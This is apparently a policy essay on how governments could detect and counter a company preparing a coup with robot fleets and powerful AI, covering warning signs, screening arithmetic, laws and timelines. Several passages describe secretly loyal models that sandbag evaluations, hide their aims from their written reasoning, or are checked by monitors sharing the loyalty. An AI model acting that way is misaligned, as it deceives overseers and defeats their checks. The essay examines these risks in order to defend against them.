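| Industry | Output beyond known sales | Auditors, tax officials, warehouse staff | Stock for a product launch | Months before use |
| Industry | Unexplained purchases of parts | Suppliers, customs officers, rival buyers | Hoarding before a shortage or tariff | Before the machines exist |
| Industry | Sites closed to inspection | Safety inspectors, insurers | Trade secrets | From construction onwards |
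| Computing | Undisclosed internal models | Researchers, data-centre operators | Testing before release | Perhaps a year or more ahead |
| Computing | Executives' unmonitored access | Security staff, board members | Speed, legal caution | Possibly before anyone plans a coup |
| Computing | Weapons research | Engineers, reviewers of AI logs | A defence contract | Before weapons production |
| Staff | AI replaces staff and reports to one person | Employees, board members | Lower costs | Over months or years |
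| Staff | Departures from security and audit teams | Colleagues, recruiters, journalists | Better pay elsewhere | When staff first object |
| Staff | Whistleblowers | Regulators, legislators, reporters | A grudge or a misunderstanding | When someone understands the plan |
| Politics | Waived oversight | Legislators, courts, auditors | A real emergency | Months or years ahead |
| Politics | Irregular procurement | Auditors, losing bidders | Urgent military need | Before delivery |
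| Politics | A growing personal guard | Other security services, journalists | Threats to the leader's life | Once the unit starts to form |

Most of the early signs are weak evidence that a company is preparing a coup. Buying ammunition for warehouse robots would be much stronger evidence, but a company on the slow route to power might not do this until it had decided to convert its factories, and the state would then have a few months left to react.

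### Factories and parts

Governments already hold some of the figures they would need to compare a robot maker's purchases with its sales. Customs officers record imports, tax officials see what a company says its stock is worth, and statistical offices ask manufacturers what they produce. But the law often keeps these records apart, for good reasons. The US Census Bureau, for instance, is not allowed to give a company's survey answers to the police. An official who suspected a company would usually have to ask it or its suppliers for the figures.

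A company's refusal to admit inspectors is a weak sign on its own. An American company can lawfully insist that workplace safety inspectors get a warrant, and it might do so only to protect a manufacturing secret. The refusal is a stronger sign if the company had let inspectors in for years and suddenly stopped.

Forethought proposes judging machinery by what it could produce, whatever its owner says it is for, which avoids guessing at motives. A factory that could quickly and discreetly switch from general-purpose robots to autonomous weapons would get close oversight from the start. The rule would be expensive because it would cover every successful robot maker, but inspectors would already know the site, the staff and the normal level of output when something changed.

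### Computers and models

Every AI company tests models before releasing them, so an unreleased model is weak evidence of a planned coup by itself. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to keep more of their best systems in-house, some of them permanently. A system that speeds up AI research might be worth more to its developer if kept private than if sold. As secret models become more dangerous, more of them may therefore also have an innocent explanation.

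Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power from its chip purchases and electricity use, but they can't tell from those figures what each person does with it. Ordinary variation in a data centre's workload could easily hide the 1 per cent that Davidson imagines a leader diverting. Detecting that diversion would require records of who used which model, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Forethought wants companies to share such records with trusted outsiders.

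A single request can look as innocent as the persuasive email described earlier, so Forethought recommends that companies search their logs for patterns across many sessions, as well as blocking dangerous requests as they arrive. It also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

Executives' access is easier to check than their intentions, because it is possible to verify whether logs of their sessions exist. A chief executive might want an exemption from logging for an ordinary reason, such as avoiding records that a court could later demand. But a board could refuse the exemption without deciding whether he was plotting.

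Forethought also proposes that companies take a digital fingerprint of each model when training ends. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's contents, with copies stored in several places. If a later check produces a different code, someone has altered the model. Engineers routinely alter models, so the warning sign would be a change that nobody had recorded. The fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty that was already in the model when training ended.

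Test scores could also mislead an investigator. Forethought warns that a small group could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly in evaluations so that outsiders underestimate it. A company whose engineering improves much faster than seems possible with its known models might deserve more attention than one with an impressive score.

### People who leave and people who talk

Many companies hope to replace staff with AI, so a shrinking payroll is a weak sign. It matters more who can instruct the AI systems and who checks those instructions. Forethought recommends that separate human teams keep control of different stages of AI development even after AI could do all the work. If a company put every stage under one person, it would lose that safeguard and most of the people who could report a problem.

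Departures are similarly ambiguous, since AI researchers often leave for higher pay. Thirty researchers joining a rival may mean nothing. It would be more worrying if three of the five people who could read the chief executive's logs left in the same month. Their reasons for leaving would matter, but a strict confidentiality agreement might stop them from giving any.

A whistleblower can tell investigators what the robots are for, which a count of them would not reveal. A single accuser may be mistaken or malicious, but can also point to a document or server that someone else can check. A state would need to create a safe reporting channel before robots replaced the factory workers who could use it.

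### Guards, waivers and contracts

A president or general preparing a coup would leave more evidence in government records than in a supplier's order records. Leaders need protection, so the size of a personal guard is less informative than its equipment and chain of command. Auditors might ask why bodyguards needed hundreds of armed drones, or why the unit no longer reported to the defence ministry.

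Emergencies produce many of the same signs, because officials waive tests and skip competitive bidding when a war is going badly. A waiver is more suspicious if the government keeps renewing it after the emergency ends, and more suspicious still if it covers only the units around the leader.

Davidson would add the measures political scientists already use to track democracy, including press freedom, fair elections, censorship and state surveillance, but these take time to compile. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the danger might arise and be settled within a single four-year term. An annual index would then give only a few readings before the outcome was known.

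### One plot among ten thousand companies

Suppose a state screens 10,000 companies, one of which is preparing a coup. Its test has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the plotter and a 1 per cent chance of flagging any given honest company. On average, it will raise 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Although the test sounds accurate, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms will be true.

The problem is that honest companies outnumber the plotter so heavily. More signs can overcome this if they are independent, meaning that an honest company which shows one is no likelier than any other to show the next. With *n* such signs, all of them present and each as accurate as the test above,

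*odds that the company is plotting = (1/9,999) × (0.9/0.01)ⁿ*

Each sign multiplies the odds by 90. The table shows what happens if the state raises an alarm only when a company shows a certain number of signs.

| Signs needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the plotter | Honest companies flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with only one checked | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
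| Both of two | 81% | 1 | 45% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 3 | 25% |
| All three | 73% | 0.01 | 99% |

If a state requires all three signs before raising an alarm, the alarm is almost conclusive, but the state would miss more than a quarter of plotters. Requiring any two of the three catches more plotters than relying on a single sign, and flags only three honest companies. That seems a good rule for starting a discreet inquiry but a very bad one for seizing a factory, because three out of four flagged owners would be innocent.

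In practice, signs often share an innocent cause. A robot maker that wins a defence contract might buy unexplained parts, close its site to visitors and begin weapons research in the same month. If 30 per cent of the honest companies that showed one sign also showed a second, requiring both would flag 30 honest companies instead of the one expected if the signs were unrelated, and only 2.6 per cent of alarms would be true. Combining signs from different groups helps because they are less likely to share a harmless explanation, as with a supplier's report of strange orders and an engineer's complaint about missing logs.

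All these figures hold only if there is a plotter to find. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the share of true alarms under the two-of-three rule would fall from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. The 90 and 1 per cent rates are also invented, and a plotter who knew what investigators were looking for would be harder to catch than those rates suggest.

Screening fewer companies would help at least as much as a better test. Perhaps 50 companies in a country have either the most advanced AI or factories that could make robots in large numbers. If one of those 50 were plotting, the original single sign would produce, on average, 0.9 true alarms and about 0.5 false ones, so almost two-thirds of alarms would be true. This is a practical argument for Forethought's rule of watching factories that could make weapons, whoever owns them.

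### How well coup forecasting works

Forecasters of ordinary coups have struggled with the same arithmetic, even with hundreds of past cases to learn from. The best-known project, CoupCast, began at the American non-profit One Earth Future. Each month it estimated the chance that a coup would overthrow each national leader. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, it combined two kinds of statistical model and used data on economic conditions, election dates and leaders' military backgrounds. It predicted the upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021, but One Earth Future's director came to doubt that such forecasts could influence policy. The project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Its public estimates end in August 2021, and its page announced a relaunch for spring 2025.

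Andreas Beger and Michael Ward published a fuller record of their forecasts in *How are coups measured?* (Predictive Heuristics). They tested the model on the years 2010 to 2019, when somebody attempted a coup in about 1.2 per cent of the country-years they examined. If you picked one country-year with an attempt and one without, the model would rank the first as riskier 81 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it gives equal weight to getting the quiet years right, and nearly all years are quiet.

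*What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) recommends a different measure for rare events, based on precision (the share of alarms that are true) and recall (the share of real events that the model predicts). Beger and Ward's model scores 0.047 on that measure. Very roughly, one in 21 of its warnings was right, about four times the rate for warnings issued at random (one in 83).

Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* reports that Burundi topped the forecast for that year, with only a 12 per cent chance of an attempt. If ten countries each have a 10 per cent risk, there will be one attempt on average, but about a third of the time there will be none. A minister might therefore find such a list hard to act on.

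Newer models draw on more kinds of data. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) report that their model gave a high probability to most of the coups from 2020 to 2023, which were not in its training data. They do not try to predict the immediate trigger, which they consider close to random. In Niger in 2023, the trigger was reportedly the sacking of the head of the presidential guard. Masunda (2025) argues that a model for the African Union could have given months of warning before Guinea's 2021 coup, but warning signs are much easier to find once you know what happened.

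People also find coups hard to predict. Before Madagascar's coup in October 2025, 95 forecasters put the chance of a successful coup in Africa within six months at 28 per cent, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*. The coup doesn't prove that forecast wrong, but a government would still have to decide whether a 28 per cent chance for a whole continent is worth acting on.

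None of these models would be much use against a company with its own robots. About 92 per cent of the coups in the IMF study took place in autocracies, so models have few examples from rich democracies to learn from. In LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, students analysed 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and found that the army's influence in government was by far the strongest predictor. A company that built its own force would not need a politically powerful army. The students' model also entirely missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings two years later.

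One of the students' methods, comparing a country's risk with its own average, could still be useful elsewhere. In 2024 the model gave Haiti a fairly low probability of a coup, about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this was 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's own average, and a few weeks later Haiti had what the students count as a coup. Investigators could likewise compare a company with its own past, because sudden secrecy at an open firm may be a stronger warning sign than secrecy at a firm that has always been secretive.

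### Two plots that gave warning

There were public signs of trouble before Prigozhin's mutiny in Russia in June 2023. His mercenary company, Wagner, had fought openly in Ukraine, largely at the state's expense, and he had spent months insulting the defence minister in online videos. On 10 June the ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. This would have ended Wagner's independence, and Prigozhin refused.

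American officials later told reporters that their agencies had seen preparations from the middle of June and had briefed leaders of Congress before the mutiny began. The head of Russia's national guard, Viktor Zolotov, said that Moscow had also received warning through leaks from Prigozhin's camp. Even so, on 24 June Wagner's men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. A column then drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, by Prigozhin's account, before he ordered it back.

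The Russian government could not have foreseen Wagner's mutiny by counting its weapons, because the government had supplied many of them and all of them had a plausible use in the war. The most informative sign was probably the defence ministry's order that Wagner's fighters sign contracts with it by 1 July, which gave Prigozhin a reason to act before then. An AI company might face a similar deadline if a government moved to break it up, as in Forethought's scenario, or to take it over. A government would therefore do well to watch a company most closely just before announcing such a step.

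German police acted earlier. On 7 December 2022 about 3,000 officers searched more than 130 properties and arrested 25 people, most of them suspected members of a group around a minor aristocrat, Heinrich XIII Prince Reuss. The group drew on the Reichsbürger movement, whose followers deny that the Federal Republic is a legitimate state. Prosecutors alleged that members planned to storm parliament with an armed force and install their own government. According to the indictment, the group had access to about 380 firearms and at least 148,000 rounds of ammunition.

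The suspects included former soldiers and a judge who had sat in parliament. Investigators had watched them for months, and prosecutors said the suspects had tried to recruit soldiers and police officers. Each approach created another potential witness. German law makes it a crime to form a terrorist organisation or prepare to overthrow the constitutional order by force, so the police did not have to wait for an attack.

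The case also shows why beliefs are a poor indicator. Germany's domestic intelligence service counted about 21,000 Reichsbürger and similar people at the time, and prosecutors charged 27 in the main case. If the police had treated membership of the movement as proof of a plot, they would have wrongly suspected nearly 800 people for each person charged. Weapons, recruitment and meetings distinguished the suspects from people who only shared their beliefs about the constitution.

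Both plots depended on human followers, and much of the warning came from people who talked to one another or to outsiders. The two cases are therefore better evidence that governments can detect traditional conspiracies than that they could detect AI-enabled ones.

### What companies have to report

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts on AI, some in force and some only proposed. They found that most could be read as covering models a company uses internally, because "deploy" need not mean public release. A few covered internal use explicitly. But a court might not choose the broad reading, and legislators have since passed more specific laws.

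California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering AI that companies use internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. They must also report serious safety incidents. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and only through a short list of causes, such as help with biological weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that escapes control. An executive's use of AI to plan a bloodless seizure of power might not meet that definition. The state also relies on the company's own assessment, which a chief executive plotting a coup could influence.

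The Californian law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. A warehouse manager who noticed 10,000 missing robots would not qualify, though more general laws on reporting crimes might protect her.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an office to oversee those developers. Illinois legislators have considered a bill that would require yearly outside audits of frontier developers. Another Illinois law, in force since January 2026, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring and dismissal. These notices might reveal that a company was automating its management, but the law's purpose is to prevent discrimination.

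The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the computing power used to train a general-purpose model passes a threshold, and to assess the serious risks of such models. The Act is less clear about models that never leave the company. It generally exempts research and development before a product goes on the market. Its preamble also exempts some purely internal uses, but says the most powerful models should always be subject to the rules. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

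None of these laws requires a company to count its robots. If a robot maker also trains a frontier model, regulators may learn about the model but not about the robots in its warehouse. Other laws cover parts of the gap. American manufacturers of military equipment must register with the State Department even if they export nothing, and owners must register most drones before flying them outdoors. These rules don't cover general-purpose robots that haven't been adapted for military use, or drones that haven't yet been flown outdoors.

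A reporting law could close much of this gap without any inquiry into motives. It might require makers of general-purpose robots to declare how many they had built, sold and kept, and who could send the machines new software. Auditors could check the totals against purchases of a few scarce parts. How often companies reported would matter, because one with a breakout time of three months could complete a breakout between two quarterly reports.

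### The danger of watching too closely

A state that searched for coup plots everywhere would gather information on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Under the single-sign test, about 100 honest companies would come under suspicion for each plotter. Investigators might read their employees' messages, and customers might leave if the suspicion became public. Officials could also falsely accuse a company of plotting because it had criticised the government.

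That kind of abuse has happened before. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a programme called COINTELPRO, which spied on and disrupted civil rights and anti-war groups in the name of national security. The Senate's Church Committee documented it in the mid-1970s, and Congress then passed a law requiring a special court to approve intelligence surveillance inside the United States.

AI makes the objection more serious because it removes the shortage of staff that used to limit surveillance. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that cheap data processing could let a government prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale. Davidson counts growing state surveillance among the signs that a coup is becoming more likely. If a government monitored everyone to prevent a coup, its surveillance system would be very useful to a president who wanted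 to carry one out.

Counting robots in the largest factories affects a few dozen companies and doesn't reveal anyone's opinions. Reading engineers' private messages is far more intrusive, and a judge should have to approve it based on evidence about a particular person. The state would miss some plots under these limits. Forethought accepts a similar trade-off when it recommends private communication tools, which protect people who organise against an overreaching government but can also protect conspirators.

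### When the plotter runs the watching agency

Police and intelligence agencies usually answer to the executive, so a president planning a coup could order them not to investigate it, or to target the people most likely to expose him. Someone outside the executive therefore has to be able to see and report the political signs, unlike the other nine in the table.

AI companies are badly placed to watch for signs of a planned coup because, according to Forethought, government contracts often require them to keep no record of how officials use their models. Legislatures often lack the security clearances and technical staff to do so. As AI takes over the work of civil servants and soldiers, there will also be fewer people who might refuse an order or leak it.

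Forethought proposes that agencies keep full logs of their use of AI and that the law treat these as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity directly to a court or a congressional committee, without needing the agency's permission. People in national security jobs would get a protected right to take concerns to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in secret programmes.

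AI systems may be easier to audit than officials. They create records automatically, and many write out their reasoning before they act. A second AI system can read that reasoning far faster than a person could. But a system with a secret loyalty might leave its real aim out of what it writes, and the system checking it might share that loyalty if both came from the same developer.

Sending alerts to several institutions only helps if the president doesn't control them all. A committee run by his party might ignore an alert, which is why Forethought wants information about AI projects to reach legislators from every major party. It would also share some of this information with academics, journalists and allied countries. Foreign governments have their own reasons to watch, and in 2023 American agencies saw Wagner's preparations from outside Russia. But an ally that warned parliament about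 the president would cause a diplomatic crisis, and he would call the warning foreign interference.

Publishing figures regularly offers some protection even against a president who controls the agencies. If a statistical office reports every three months how many armed drones each service holds, journalists and opposition politicians will notice at once when a report is missing. Someone in the government would then have to explain who stopped it, though a missing report would not prove a plot.

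## What governments could do once preparation was visible

The American government already has powers it could use against a company building a private robot force. Congress wrote most of them for other problems, such as gangsters' machine guns, shortages during the Korean War and rebellions in the early republic. Many would not apply until the company had armed a robot, broken a contract or threatened someone. The table lists the main responses short of taking the company over, from least to most forceful, along with past cases, none of which involved robots.

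| Response | Legal basis in the United States | Who must agree | How long it took in a past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and inspection | Subpoenas; search warrants under the Fourth Amendment | For a search, a judge who finds probable cause | Waco, Texas, 1992–93: over eight months from opening the inquiry to the warrant |
| Licence conditions | Aviation law for drones; nothing similar for ground robots | The regulator | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019: grounded three days after its second crash |
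| Export and procurement limits | Export Control Reform Act; federal contracting rules | The Commerce Department, usually with other departments; an agency's contracting officials | BP: barred from new federal contracts 31 months after its 2010 oil spill |
| Court orders | Emergency injunctions; antitrust law | A federal judge | Google's search monopoly: nearly five years from lawsuit to remedies |
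| Arrests | Weapons laws; seditious conspiracy | Prosecutors, and a judge or grand jury | Plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, 2020: about seven months from an informant joining the group to the arrests |
| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act | The president | General Motors ventilators, 2020: 12 days from the president's order to a contract |
| Police or military action | Ordinary police powers; the Insurrection Act for soldiers | For soldiers, the president | Little Rock, Arkansas, 1957: paratroopers arrived on the day of the president's order |

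Response times depend on which warning you count from. The US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash, but 135 days after the first. At Waco, a delivery driver reported a parcel of grenade casings addressed to a religious group, and the federal firearms agency then spent months establishing that the group was probably making illegal weapons. When its agents raided the compound, the occupants killed four of them and held out for 51 days.

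A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. But the government would have to show that the company was probably breaking a law, and owning too many warehouse robots is not illegal.

Export and procurement limits would do little against a force that a company paid for itself and meant to use at home. The Defense Production Act might do more. Presidents mostly use it to make companies produce things, but it also lets them direct scarce materials to national defence, which might include sending precision gears to customers other than that company. Presidents can also use it to make companies hand over information. In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, but he did so by executive order, which a later president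 can revoke, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The Insurrection Act gives the president more freedom than any other law in the table. He must first order the insurgents to disperse, but he doesn't need a vote in Congress, and in some circumstances he can act against a governor's wishes. In 1957 Eisenhower took command of the Arkansas National Guard, which the governor had been using to keep black pupils out of a school. A later president allied with a robot company could take the Guard from a governor who was trying to stop their coup.

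### How Germany differs

Under Germany's law on associations, the interior minister can ban a company whose purpose or activities are directed against the constitutional order, and judges review the ban afterwards. On 16 July 2024 the minister banned the company that published *Compact*, a far-right magazine. The Federal Administrative Court suspended the ban 29 days later and annulled it in June 2025. The power is fast enough to matter in a 90-day crisis, but in this case the government closed a publisher for a month without sufficient grounds.

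Germany also controls weapons more tightly. Nobody may make weapons of war without the federal government's permission, no company has a right to that permission, and the government can revoke it at any time. If police cannot defeat organised armed insurgents, the government may send soldiers to help the police, but it must withdraw them if either chamber of parliament demands it. By contrast, the American Congress must pass a resolution to end an emergency declared by the president, and the president may veto that resolution.

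Whether a crime requires more than one person would matter particularly in an AI-enabled coup. The American crime of seditious conspiracy requires at least two people, and an AI system is not legally a person, so an owner who planned everything with his own AI systems might not be guilty of it. In Germany, one person acting alone can be guilty of preparing to overthrow the constitutional order by force.

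### Whether a robot fleet is a private army

Every American state restricts private militias in some way, and the Supreme Court upheld a ban of this kind in 1886. But these laws are written for groups of people. Texas, for example, bars "a body of persons" from associating as a military company without authority, and a hundred thousand robots and their owner are not obviously a body of persons. Congress has not passed a general ban on private armies inside the United States. A bill introduced in 2024 would have created one, but it was also aimed at armed groups of people. German law has a similar limit. It punishes anyone who forms or commands an armed group without authority, and courts would normally take "group" to mean people.

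How weapons law applies to a drone or robot depends on what it carries. American civilians may not own machine guns made after May 1986, and they must register grenades, bombs and most military rockets. Someone who owned a drone armed with an unregistered grenade would therefore break federal law, and police could seize the drone without proving that anyone planned a coup. A 2018 law also bans flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the aviation regulator has approved it, but the civil penalty is at most $25,000 for each violation. No equivalent federal rule covers ground robots, though Massachusetts legislators have considered a bill against mounting weapons on robots.

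Almost none of this applies to an unarmed fleet. The fleet would be lawful until someone handed out the weapons, which could happen within a day, and police would have no weapons offence to investigate before then. A defence contractor could also lawfully hold the weapons.

A legislature could close the gap by regulating who controls robots instead of regulating weapons. It might require a licence for anyone who can direct more than, say, 5,000 general-purpose robots from one place, on the condition that nobody can change what all the robots do without a second organisation's consent. Warehouse companies would object to the cost, and their objection would be reasonable if the threshold covered every large retailer. The rule should therefore probably cover only robots that can do a guard's or a soldier's work.

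### Ninety days

Suppose a company's breakout time is 90 days, counted from its decision to convert its factories. The state must receive a warning, decide what to do and finish doing it before then:

*day of warning + days to decide + days to act < breakout time*

All the durations here are invented. If the warning comes on day 30, the decision takes 45 days and the action takes another 30, the state finishes on day 105, which is 15 days too late. If the warning comes on day 10, the state finishes on day 85, five days before the deadline. The other rows show what happens if the state speeds up a different stage.

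| Change | Warning | Days to decide | Days to act | State finishes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | 45 | 30 | Day 105 | 15 days late |
| Earlier warning | Day 10 | 45 | 30 | Day 85 | 5 days to spare |
| Response agreed beforehand | Day 30 | 14 | 30 | Day 74 | 16 days to spare |
| Inspectors already at the site | Day 30 | 45 | 7 | Day 82 | 8 days to spare |

Even with five days to spare on average, a state can easily finish too late if the time it needs is uncertain. Suppose the warning comes on day 10, the decision is equally likely to take 20, 45 or 70 days, and the action is independently equally likely to take 15, 30 or 45 days. The state still finishes on day 85 on average, but it finishes before day 90 in only five of the nine combinations, or 56 per cent of the time.

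More frequent reporting would give earlier warning. With monthly rather than quarterly stock figures, investigators would have something to question by about day 30. Employees with a safe way to report could warn them even sooner.

Deciding how to respond is likely to be the hardest stage to shorten. Japan's police planned their raid on Aum Shinrikyo for 126 days after the laboratory reported sarin. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow to respond to AI. Officials could decide faster if they had already agreed what evidence would justify which response. They would still make mistakes, since three out of four companies that showed two of the three warning signs in the earlier screening example were innocent. Any automatic response should therefore be reversible, such as an inspection or a short freeze on deliveries.

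Planning ahead would also shorten a police operation. Police would need to know the factory's layout, how to disconnect its control system and which engineers could make the machines safe, and learning this during a crisis might take weeks.

The state can also lengthen the breakout. If a court stopped deliveries of a scarce part on day 40 and production fell by half, the remaining 50 days of work would take 100. The force would then be ready on day 140, and even the slowest response in the table would arrive in time. A company that had stockpiled parts would lose much less time.

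With a shorter breakout, even a warning at the start of the conversion might come too late. If the company needed only 60 days, a government that took 75 to decide and act would have to start 15 days before the owner made his decision, when he had not yet chosen to do anything wrong. For a defence contractor that could simply keep the weapons it was due to deliver, the only useful precautions might be those in force before it made the weapons.

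### Reasons to strike early

A government that prepares to intervene may push a plotter into attacking sooner. In 1920 Germany's defence minister ordered a naval brigade of several thousand men to disband, partly to meet the peace treaty's limits. Thirteen days later the brigade marched into Berlin in support of the Kapp Putsch. The government fled, but civil servants refused to cooperate, workers went on strike and the coup collapsed within days. The plotters of Turkey's July 2016 coup attempt reportedly planned to start at three in the morning, but moved it forward to the previous evening when they feared discovery. Millions of people were still awake, and many went into the streets to resist.

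Both coups failed, which suggests that forcing plotters to hurry can help the state. In an invented example, an owner has a 20 per cent chance of success if he attacks today and a 60 per cent chance if he finishes building his force first. If the government has an even chance of stopping him before he finishes, waiting gives him a 30 per cent chance, so he waits. If the government raises its chance of stopping him to 80 per cent, waiting gives him only a 12 per cent chance, so he attacks at once. His best chance of success has fallen from 30 per cent to 20, but the country now faces an attack that might otherwise never have happened.

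The result changes if the half-built force is nearly useless. If an immediate attack would succeed only 2 per cent of the time, it would be unattractive even if the company faced an 80 per cent chance of being stopped while it waited. A government should therefore prefer to act before the company has many armed machines, and should secure the weapons and control systems before announcing a lawsuit or a new tax.

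The example also leaves out surrender. An owner who expects to lose everything may think he has little to lose by fighting. More owners might surrender if they could keep a lawful business in exchange for giving up control of the robots' software. The offer would look like a reward for plotting, and some innocent owners would resent having to accept it, but it would be less destructive than a battle over a factory.

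### False alarms

A leader could invent a plot to justify his own coup. In September 1972 President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines announced martial law, citing communist subversion and a reported ambush of his defence minister's car the night before. The minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, said in 1986 that the ambush had been staged, though he later withdrew the admission. Marcos stayed in power until 1986.

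A president could use a false alarm about a robot company to gain control of its machines, a force Marcos never had. He might claim that the owner was about to attack, produce faked AI logs as evidence, and send soldiers to seize the fleet. Few outsiders would have the technical knowledge to dispute the logs quickly. The danger would be greatest if the company had in fact behaved suspiciously, since even honest officials might then help him.

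One protection is to let the government stop the machines but not use them. The law could require officials who seized a fleet to switch it off and place the control keys with a court, and could forbid any agency to deploy it. A president could still disable a fleet to prevent a coup, but would have little reason to invent a plot in order to take the robots.

Governments could also require more people to approve a response, but each approval takes time. If five approvals each took six days, they would use up a third of a 90-day breakout. Stronger responses could therefore require more approvals than weaker ones. One judge might freeze deliveries for two weeks while legislators from more than one party examined the evidence, but only a legislative vote could extend the freeze or authorise the use of soldiers. Legislatures can vote quickly, as South Korea's National Assembly did when it rejected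 martial law within hours.

### Overseeing AI weapons research

Forethought argues that protections must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and wants both the executive and the legislature to employ people who understand the technology. It also thinks powerful leaders have a reason to agree to these protections early. While they don't know who will control the best AI, each has to worry that a rival might use it against them. Their incentives would change once one leader was clearly ahead.

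Governments could start with weapons research, because a design programme would usually come before the weapons. They have regulated dangerous work inside private companies before. When the United States opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954, it required companies to hold a federal licence to operate, according to an opinion piece on AI regulation in Common Dreams. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies that handle certain dual-use chemicals must declare them, and international inspectors can visit some plants at 48 hours' notice. If the owner refuses to let them in, the American government can ask a judge for a warrant.

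A similar rule could require any company whose AI designs weapons to register each project, name the government customer and keep complete records of the AI's work. Inspectors would compare the designs and prototypes with the contract. Weapons research without a government customer would be an offence, so the state could intervene without proving that anyone intended a coup.

AI would be harder to inspect than chemical weapons production. A poison gas plant needs particular equipment and materials, whereas an AI system can design a drone on the same chips used to answer customers' emails. Inspectors would depend on the company's records, and an owner who controlled them could leave things out. Inspectors would also learn how to make the most dangerous weapons. If they reported only to the president, he could get designs from them that no other part of the state had seen, which is a good reason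 for some inspectors to report to the legislature.

### Washington at the end of 2026

No American law required any of this at the beginning of December 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms partly as "police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce the agreement in court and that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir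 attended without signing.

The White House's AI accord with industry leaders was a response to AI systems that had hacked other organisations, and it would do little to prevent a coup by the owners of such systems. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), asks each company to ensure its technology "behaves as intended". An AI system that put its owner's orders above the law would meet that commitment if its owner had intended it to do so. The four commitments cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but not robots or conventional weapons. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the commitments do not cover the robots that Tesla, another of his companies, is building. A truly independent board committee might still help by noticing that a chief executive had unmonitored access to models.

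*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI. Their proposals differed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. He rejected a full pause but wanted the government to be able to stop the training or release of a dangerous model. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers cross each threshold, but they did not name a law or an enforcer.

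Two of these ideas could make a coup harder, although OpenAI and Amodei were mainly worried about losing control of AI. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Investigators looking for a secret loyalty would also need to be able to do that. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A compulsory wait would make it harder for one developer to turn a small lead into the kind of dominance that Forethought fears, provided inspectors could tell whether developers were complying.

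A power to block releases would not stop a plotter who never meant to release his best model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed risk assessments would also apply before training and internal use, which is much more relevant to a coup. However, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an earlier Anthropic draft bill, leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Like California's reporting law, the draft could miss a bloodless seizure of power. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after safety campaigners complained that it would make dangerous models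 harder to stop.

Enforcement is another weakness. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required risk reports would be hard to game, and asks who would judge whether they were good enough. According to the same essay, companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, an excuse a plotter could also use. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's rules would impose costs that only giants could afford, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the Axios column. Rules aimed only at coups could mostly avoid that problem by exempting small developers, because a company needs a large lead in AI to build its own force in the way Forethought describes.

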